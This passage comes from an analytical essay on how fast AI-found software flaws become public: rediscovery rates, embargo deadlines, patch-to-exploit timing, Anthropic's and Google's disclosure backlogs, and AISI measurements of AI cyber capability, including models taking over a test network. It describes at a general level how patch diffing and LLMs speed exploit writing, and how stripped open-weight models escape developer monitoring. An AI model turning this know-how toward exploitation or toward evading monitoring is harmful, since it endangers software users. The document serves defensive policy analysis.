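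Herr and colleagues instead counted duplicate reports, treating a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties reported it before a patch became public. The first version of their paper, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were rediscovered within a year, according to the security news site Naked Security. In October they lowered the estimate because some duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. The revised count covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and 340 of them (12.7 per cent) had at least one duplicate. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android.

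The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart asked how often one group's private exploits surfaced in public, and that group had kept flaws that were useful for attacks. Herr and colleagues asked how often any two reporters told a vendor about the same flaw, in popular programs that many people searched for rewards. Less serious flaws also seem to attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues rediscovery rates of 16.9 per cent for its most severe category and 28.1 per cent for the next. The flaws that AI developers now report in bulk look more like Herr and colleagues' sample than like a stockpile of attack tools, so that study's 12.7 per cent is the better baseline for them.

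Both rates are probably too low. The Intercept reports that Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, objected to the RAND figure because it leaves out flaws that governments and criminals find and keep secret. Records of duplicate discoveries are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one of them.

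### From a yearly rate to a 90-day embargo

If the yearly rate is *r*, a flaw has a 1 − *r* chance of getting through a year without anyone else finding it. Assuming the risk is the same every day, its chance of being found again within *T* days is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365)

If the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 5.7 per cent a year, the chance over a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, it is about 5.4 per cent. On those numbers, a finder in 2017 could reasonably expect that no one else would find the flaw before the deadline.

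But the risk varied from day to day. Herr and colleagues recorded when the duplicates arrived and also give RAND's figure for 90 days.

| Data | Yearly rate | Formula's result for 90 days | Measured after about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private exploits | 5.7% | 1.4% | Under 1% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the formula gives less than a third of the true figure, because most duplicates came soon after the first report. Some of this clustering comes from the method, which misses later rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public.

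Google and Anthropic have announced 30-day deadlines. According to the formula, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 removes about two-thirds of the risk of rediscovery. In the Chrome data, 6.9 per cent of flaws had a duplicate after one month and 9.5 per cent after three, so the same cut would have reduced the risk by only about 27 per cent. For Android, the reduction would have been 31 per cent. If AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, a shorter deadline will help less than the formula suggests, because rediscovery often happens in the first few weeks.

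### Rediscovery in 2026

Nearly everyone who handles these reports says that different people finding the same flaw independently has become more common. Anthropic and Silvanovich both gave this as a reason for shorter deadlines, but neither published figures on how often it happens. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, has seen different groups report the same problem within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

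There appears to be no measurement for 2026 comparable to those of 2017. The closest evidence is a remark on a security mailing list. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Bagnall (2026) replied that for the file-sharing program Samba it was "maybe a third" of valid security bugs, apparently meaning the share that more than one person had found. That would be well above 12.7 per cent, but it is one developer's impression of one project.

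Anthropic's ledger gives another rough indication of how often flaws are rediscovered. About 9 per cent of its fixed entries in September were flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This figure leaves out flaws that somebody else found but nobody patched. The ledger's duplicates are not evidence of rediscovery if they are Claude's own repeats. Herr and colleagues excluded repeats of that kind.

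In April, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online store for free. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, and asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. Someone who sorts incoming reports described near-identical reports arriving within days of an AI tool's first discovery.

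We can't estimate from his case how often a flaw is found more than once. Suppose that of 100 flaws, 99 have one reporter each and one has eleven. Ten of the 110 reporters, or 9 per cent, will learn that somebody else reported their flaw first, although only 1 per cent of the flaws were reported more than once. People who write about duplicates are likely to be among the ten. The store's flaw was also probably easy to find, since so many people found it.

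All eleven people told the company, so the embargo held in that case too. Rediscovery ends an embargo only when the new finder publishes the flaw or attacks with it, so duplicates could become far more common without the public learning of any flaw sooner. But more duplicates would make secrecy less valuable, an argument Project Zero (2019) was already making when it wrote that attackers were finding or acquiring many of the flaws that defenders report.

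### How a patch gives a flaw away

A patch changes the faulty code, so anyone who has both the old and new versions can look for the change. This is simple with open-source software, because the public repository shows every changed line. With closed software, an attacker can compare the two compiled programs function by function to find the parts that differ.

In the picture-library example, the comparison would reveal a new line that rejects pictures above a certain width. The line shows where the mistake was and which value triggers it. An attacker can then make a picture wider than the limit, open it in the old version, and see whether the program crashes. Using the crash to take control of the machine takes more work, and some flaws never allow it.

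It used to be slow to find the one change that matters for security among the hundreds a release may contain, and slow to write the exploit, which took skill. Ablon and Bogart put the median time to develop an exploit at 22 days once the group had found a usable flaw. LLMs help with both steps. Anand took the patches for several flaws in React, a widely used tool for building websites, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a model's help. This was an easy test, because React's developers had published an explanation of the flaws and the exploit could only knock a site offline, not take it over. Calif's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, described earlier, was much more dangerous and took eight hours with Claude.

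These cases explain why Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and exploit as zero, though she doesn't claim that every attacker has an exploit the moment a patch appears. A vendor can't know how fast the quickest attacker is, so planning for no delay is safer than counting on a few weeks. She also encourages vendors to prepare other ways of protecting users, such as temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program.

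### Dirty Frag's five-day embargo

Most accounts of failed embargoes in 2026 mention two discoveries in the Linux kernel. The first, Copy Fail, had been in the kernel for nine years and let an ordinary user take full control of almost any Linux machine. The security company Theori found it with help from its own AI tools and published it in late April. Around the same time, an independent researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, found a similar pair of flaws called Dirty Frag.

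| Date in 2026 | What happened to Dirty Frag |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Kim reports it privately to the Linux maintainers |
| 5 May | A fix for one of the two flaws appears in a public repository |
| 7 May | An outside developer publishes an exploit for that flaw, and Kim releases his full account |
| 12 May | Planned end of the embargo |

The embargo agreed with Linux distributors was meant to last five days but failed within hours. The Decoder attributes this to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. The developer of one early exploit, who goes by SiCk, gave a different account in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) on the day the exploit came out. SiCk says the exploit came from the public fix, after another security researcher had openly compared that fix to Copy Fail. SiCk had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and did not know when it was due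 to end. SiCk also told iTnews that no AI was involved.

So Dirty Frag probably got out because a person read a patch that revealed the flaw, not because several people with AI tools found it at once, as is usually said. SiCk vouched for only one exploit, so there could have been another source, but there is no sign of one. James (2026), of the Linux distribution Gentoo, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and took the episode as a sign of how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

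The embargo also protected less than it seemed to. Schaumann (2026) quotes a message from Kim that dates the public fix for that flaw to 5 May, two days before the distributors' embargo began. Under the distributors' own rules, the flaw probably already counted as public by then.

The second flaw was still secret and had no fix, and SiCk's exploit did not use it. Kim consulted the maintainers and published both flaws at their request, according to The Record. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder. Once part of a private report gets out, the finder may decide that the rest is no longer worth keeping secret, and publishing it exposes users to more than the original patch had revealed.

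### Why secrecy still has some value

Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation took much the same view as Torvalds, and wrote in April that he was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with an LLM. He also wanted people to avoid using LLMs to write patches or descriptions for flaws under embargo. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, answered that an embargo of at most 14 days is far shorter than the time it takes to train a new model, so what one user enters is unlikely to appear in a model's answers to others before the embargo ends. He thinks the real problem is that finding flaws has become much easier while fixing them has not, and that dropping embargoes wouldn't change this.

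Figures on attacks also suggest that most flaws stay secret until they are disclosed. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them. CyberScoop reports that this share, 1.3 per cent, is in line with the rate for all flaws. According to Joos (2026), attackers struck on or before the day of disclosure in about 23 per cent of cases, which must include only flaws with known attacks. If both percentages hold for flaws in general, attackers are known to have exploited about three flaws in every thousand on or before the day of disclosure. The real number is higher, because some attacks go unnoticed.

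The same data suggest that the zero delay shouldn't be taken literally. Among flaws with a known attack, the median time from disclosure to the first attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier but still far longer than 30 minutes. Some of those attacks will have started before anyone noticed them, and attackers ignore many flaws they could exploit. Still, a gap of months suggests that many attackers wait for someone to publish an exploit instead of building one from the patch.

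Attackers didn't have to wait for the details of Copy Fail. A 732-byte script was enough to take over a machine, and Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days of its publication, according to The Decoder. This one case doesn't prove that the attackers needed the script, but it is consistent with the view that full details mainly help people who could not have worked them out alone, and that withholding them for a few weeks after a patch still protects users who are slow to update.

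### Who found it first?

When an embargo fails, the public gets the details sooner. Kim's full account of Dirty Frag came out 7 days after his private report, instead of 12. It did not show whether an AI had found the flaws before he did. When Theori published Copy Fail, it said its scans had found more flaws in the same area of the kernel, which it was still disclosing privately. It is not known whether those flaws included Dirty Frag. If they did, an AI system had already found one of the year's most serious Linux flaws, but the public record credits Kim.

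For an AI result like that, the publication lag would have only partly ended on 7 May. Outsiders could test the flaw from that day, but they would still need evidence from Theori to check the AI's part in it. A later report from Theori would look like a claim made after the fact unless the company had already published a hash of it.

Evidence is also lost when several people report the same flaw. Suppose the eleven people who reported the online store's flaw had used four different AI models between them. That would show that the ability to find it was already widespread. But a public notice, if the store ever issued one, might well name only the first reporter, and the record would then show at most one model's success. The more often AI systems find the same flaws, the more of their successes go unrecorded.

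## How large is the lag when the delays are added up?

A finding's publication lag is the sum of three waits: from discovery to the private report, from the report to a fix, and from the fix to the publication of full details. The total is about three weeks for the flaws disclosed fastest. It could exceed three years for a flaw at the back of a review queue, and some findings will never become public. An average would be misleading because it would have to leave out the findings that stay secret, which have no end date.

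### Four routes

The table shows the delays in disclosing a flaw that Claude finds in open-source software, under Anthropic's present rules and under its rules for flaws reported from January 2027. The flaw may become public quickly or only at the deadline, be held up before or after it is reported, or never become public. Figures are in days and are marked M if measured, P if set by policy and A if assumed.

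| Route | Discovery to report | Report to fix | Fix to full details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, 2026 rules | 0–14 A | 6–14 M | 13 M to 45 P | 19–73 |
| Quick, 2027 rules | 0–14 A | 6–14 M | 13 M to 30 P | 19–58 |
| Held to the deadline, 2026 rules | 0–14 A | 90 P | 45 P | 135–149 |
| Held to the deadline, 2027 rules | 0–14 A | 30–45 P | 30 P | 60–89 |
| Stuck in review, 2026 rules | 600–1,200 A | 90 P | 45 P | 735–1,335 |
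| Stuck in review, 2027 rules | 600–1,200 A | 30–45 P | 30 P | 660–1,275 |
| Overdue, 2026 rules | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least 280 M |
| Never published, any rules | Unknown | Perhaps never | Never | No end date |

The 14 days of checking come from the invented picture library. The quick repairs range from FreeBSD's six days for its file-server flaw to the two-week average in Anthropic's May update. A candidate in the middle of the 40-month review queue would wait 600 days, and one at the end would wait 1,200. Both figures come from a measured pace and hold only if that pace stays the same and the firms take candidates in order. Serious-looking candidates, which go to the firms first, should wait less. The 280 days apply to any of the ten flaws overdue in June that are still unpublished in mid-December.

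For a serious flaw held to the deadline, the new rules cut the lag from 135 days to 60, not counting the time for checking. A serious flaw at the back of the review queue would also become public 75 days sooner, but the wait would still be about three and a half years.

The deadline rows assume that the maintainer releases a fix on the last allowed day. Anthropic has added a step for maintainers who don't reply. After 15 days, it aims to take the report to an outside coordinator, which leaves 15 days before the deadline for a serious flaw. It aims to publish when the deadline expires, but the policy doesn't specify when full technical details will follow if there is no patch, so some of these flaws may end up in the last row.

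Google's Project Zero has no quicker route for flaws that are fixed early, because Silvanovich's schedule runs only from the date of the report. With the same allowance for checking, the total is 90–104 days now, 60–74 from February 2027 and 30–44 from January 2028. If a flaw is fixed a week after the report, the public currently waits 90 days to learn about it from Google and 52 from Anthropic. In 2028 the wait will be 30 days for Google and 37 for Anthropic.

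### How growth hides findings

A large share of findings would not yet be public even if every reviewer and maintainer met every deadline. Suppose an AI system's total number of findings doubles every 100 days, and each finding becomes public 100 days after its discovery. If the total is 400 today, it was 200 a hundred days ago, so only half of the findings are public.

More generally, if the total doubles every *D* days and each finding waits *L* days, the share that is public is:

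2^(−*L*/*D*)

Anthropic's total reports to maintainers rose from 1,596 on 22 May to 5,087 on 2 November. That is 1.67 doublings in 164 days, or a doubling about every 98 days. The first row of the table below uses this rate. The second assumes the total grew steadily by 21 reports a day, which fits the same two totals equally well. The third uses the growth in Claude's candidate findings, which was slower.

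| Growth | Public after a 135-day wait | After 90 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports double every 98 days | 38% | 53% | 81% |
| Reports grow by 21 a day | 44% | 62% | 87% |
| Candidates double every 227 days | 66% | 76% | 91% |

Anthropic changed how it counted between the two dates, which affects all three rows. Adding other Claude models to the count makes growth look faster, and removing duplicate reports makes it look slower.

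The meaning of a direct report changed too. In May, a copy of Anthropic's dashboard described 1,129 findings as sent straight to maintainers "at their request". By November, the dashboard's description no longer limited these reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Some of the growth in reports may reflect a decision to send more of them unchecked rather than an improvement in what Claude can find.

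Even the lowest figure in the table is far above the share of reported findings that were actually public, which was about 4 per cent in November. Growth and a full 135-day wait alone would have hidden 62 per cent of reported findings. About 96 per cent were hidden, so roughly a third of all reported findings were hidden for other reasons, mainly missing patches and late publication.

Growth may be faster at Google. If Silvanovich's team went from finding three flaws a year in a product to three a week, and the change took one year, the rate doubled about every 64 days. At that pace, 38 per cent of the flaws found so far would be public with a 90-day wait, and 72 per cent with a 30-day wait. This is only an illustration, because she gives neither the exact numbers nor the period.

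### From days to capability

AI systems improve while the details of a flaw remain unpublished. AISI measures this improvement with a cyber time horizon. Like METR's measure, it is based on how long tasks take a skilled human, but it gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

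If the length doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) during a lag of *L* days. For a doubling time of 4.7 months, *T* is about 143 days. The table also uses two estimates from outside AISI's tests. One comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The other, in the last row, covers software tasks in general, and AISI calculated it from METR's data.

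| Estimate | Doubling time | 30-day lag | 90-day lag | 135-day lag | 280-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| METR's data, including Mythos Preview | 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The choice of estimate makes little difference for a 30-day lag but a large difference for a flaw that is months overdue. Even so, under every estimate, the best systems can by then handle tasks at least twice as long as they could when one of them found the flaw.

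These factors may already be too low. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than both of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not say whether they had started a faster trend or were isolated jumps. On 1 December it reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI called this a rapid advance since April. But success or failure on a single network isn't enough to estimate a new doubling time.

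Sudden jumps in capability also make a short lag matter more than the table suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Anthropic's staff had the model for 42 days before the public heard of it. At AISI's February rate, 42 days of steady progress would lengthen the tasks by a factor of only 1.2. But an outsider who had extended the public trend to March would have underestimated the model by about seven months of progress.

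Another way to judge a lag is by what attackers will have when it ends. AISI describes the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as preparation time for defenders. Lyptus put that gap at about 5.7 months, or 173 days. Someone who waits 135 days for the details before taking a new ability seriously has used up nearly four-fifths of that time. A 30-day wait would use up about a sixth.

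### Why task length is a rough guide

A factor of 1.9 in task length doesn't mean that the hidden flaws are 1.9 times as numerous or dangerous. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises with a weakness for the model to find and exploit, so they don't measure how many flaws remain in real software. A model that handles longer tasks may find few additional flaws in a program as carefully examined as curl.

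The human times are uncertain as well. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AI also struggles with some jobs that people do quickly, and it easily completes others that people find hard.

Raising the token limit on a test can lengthen a model's measured horizon by more than months of progress would. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says that without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Lyptus found that raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens lengthened one model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, which equals ten months of progress at Lyptus's own rate. An attacker with a large budget could therefore be further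 ahead of the published measurements than one would expect from any disclosure deadline.

Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in ability. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the institute's earlier company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version it first tested. The newer version also completed an industrial simulation that the first had failed. Anthropic's dashboard says that an "early snapshot" of the model produced some of its findings. When the details of those findings come out under the name Mythos Preview, they may reflect the abilities of a weaker system than the one people then know by that name.

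Tests also take time to build. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will about double in the time it takes to build such a test.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the result's limits. No security staff were watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' usual protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still calls its findings a conservative estimate, partly because larger budgets or a human guide might improve the results. The two Astra models can probably do more than the test showed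 in some respects, but less against a company with security staff watching its network.

### Which delay matters most

Changing one delay at a time shows how much each adds to the total lag. The table starts with a flaw that takes 70 days to fix, roughly the median for Project Zero's 2026 reports, and its details are published 45 days after the fix. In one column, the finder reports the flaw after 14 days. In the other, the flaw first waits 600 days for review, about half the length of Anthropic's queue.

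| Change | Lag if reported after 14 days | Lag if reported after 600 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 129 | 715 |
| Deadline cut from 90 to 30 days, and the maintainer meets it | 89 | 675 |
| Wait after the fix cut from 45 to 30 days | 114 | 700 |
| Repair time halved | 94 | 680 |
| Review capacity doubled | 122 | 415 |

For the promptly reported flaw, the shorter deadline saves the most time, 40 days, but only by making the maintainer work faster. If the maintainer ignores the deadline, it saves no time before full details come out. For the flaw in the queue, the same deadline cuts the wait by less than 6 per cent, while doubling the number of reviewers would cut it by 42 per cent.

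Human review limits the number of reports Anthropic can send, but the later stages are slower, so more reviewers are probably not the main need. On an average day between May and November, outside firms reviewed about 27 candidates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports and maintainers released 3.2 known patches. The ledger had 27 fixed entries soon after its launch, according to VulnCheck, and 217 in November, a gain of about 1.2 a day.

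Doubling the number of reviews in that period would have added 4,476 reviews. At November's rates, those would have led to about 1,300 more reports and at most 160 more patches. If maintainers were already working as fast as they could, there would have been no additional patches. Doubling the speed of repair would have added 532 patches. A finding in the queue waits longest for review, but repair does more to limit how many findings become public.

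Publishing on a fixed date removes that limit. If Anthropic had released every report's details after 90 days, patched or not, about 2,700 would have been public in November instead of 217, according to the growth formula. With a 30-day rule, it would have been about 4,100. Outsiders would have learned far more about what Claude can do, but at least 2,000 of the flaws published under the 90-day rule would have had no known patch, a serious risk to users.

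Even then, no deadline would apply to the findings still waiting for review. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of its 37,966 candidates, so publishing each one on the day it was reported would have left 87 per cent unpublished. Many of those are duplicates or mistakes, but someone has to check them to find out which. Maintainers will patch others before Anthropic reports them, so those will become public without Claude's name. VulnCheck expects more such cases as the backlog ages.

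A shorter deadline could lengthen the wait before the report, because Anthropic paces its reports to what maintainers can absorb. Suppose Claude finds 60 flaws in a project whose maintainer can fix five a month. With the old 90-day deadline, Anthropic can have 15 reports open at a time without making the maintainer late. With the new 30-day deadline, it can have five. The maintainer finishes the last repair after twelve months in both cases, but Anthropic reports that flaw after nine months under the old deadline and after eleven under the new one. Measured from report to fix, repairs would appear three times as fast, although the maintainer worked no faster. The details would come out 15 days sooner, but only because the wait after the fix is shorter.

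Shorter deadlines therefore help most when the finder reports promptly and the maintainer has time to spare, which is often true of Google's reports but mostly not of Claude's backlog.

### What the sum leaves out

These estimates cover only findings that somebody intended to report or at least counted. They leave out most of what Anthropic's partners found in their own systems, and break-ins that nobody has noticed. The largest omission is probably the work of states and criminals, who have no reason to publish a flaw they can still use. Ablon and Bogart's study of a private collection of exploits gives some idea of how long such flaws stay secret. The collection began in 2002, and many of the flaws behind it were still unknown to the public at the time of the study.

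If a share *u* of all findings will never become public, the growth formula becomes:

(1 − *u*) × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

Suppose half of the flaws that AI systems find are held by people who will never disclose them. With a 90-day wait, about 26 per cent of flaws would then be public instead of 53 per cent, and removing the wait would raise the share only to 50 per cent. The true share that is never disclosed, *u*, is unknown because only the people withholding the flaws could report it.

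Attacks sometimes reveal a little of this hidden part. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. News that an attacker used AI may not reveal which flaw the attacker used, whether a model found it or how long the attacker had known about it, so the publication lag can continue after the attack becomes public.

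Developers can watch for misuse of the models they run themselves, as Anthropic did when it noticed the espionage campaign in 2025. But AISI warns that once a developer releases an open-weight model, users can strip out its safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody can monitor them. If a stripped model were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker would need little money to use it, since Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. If the attacker found a new flaw and kept quiet, the public could not learn of it until a victim noticed the attack or somebody else found the same flaw.
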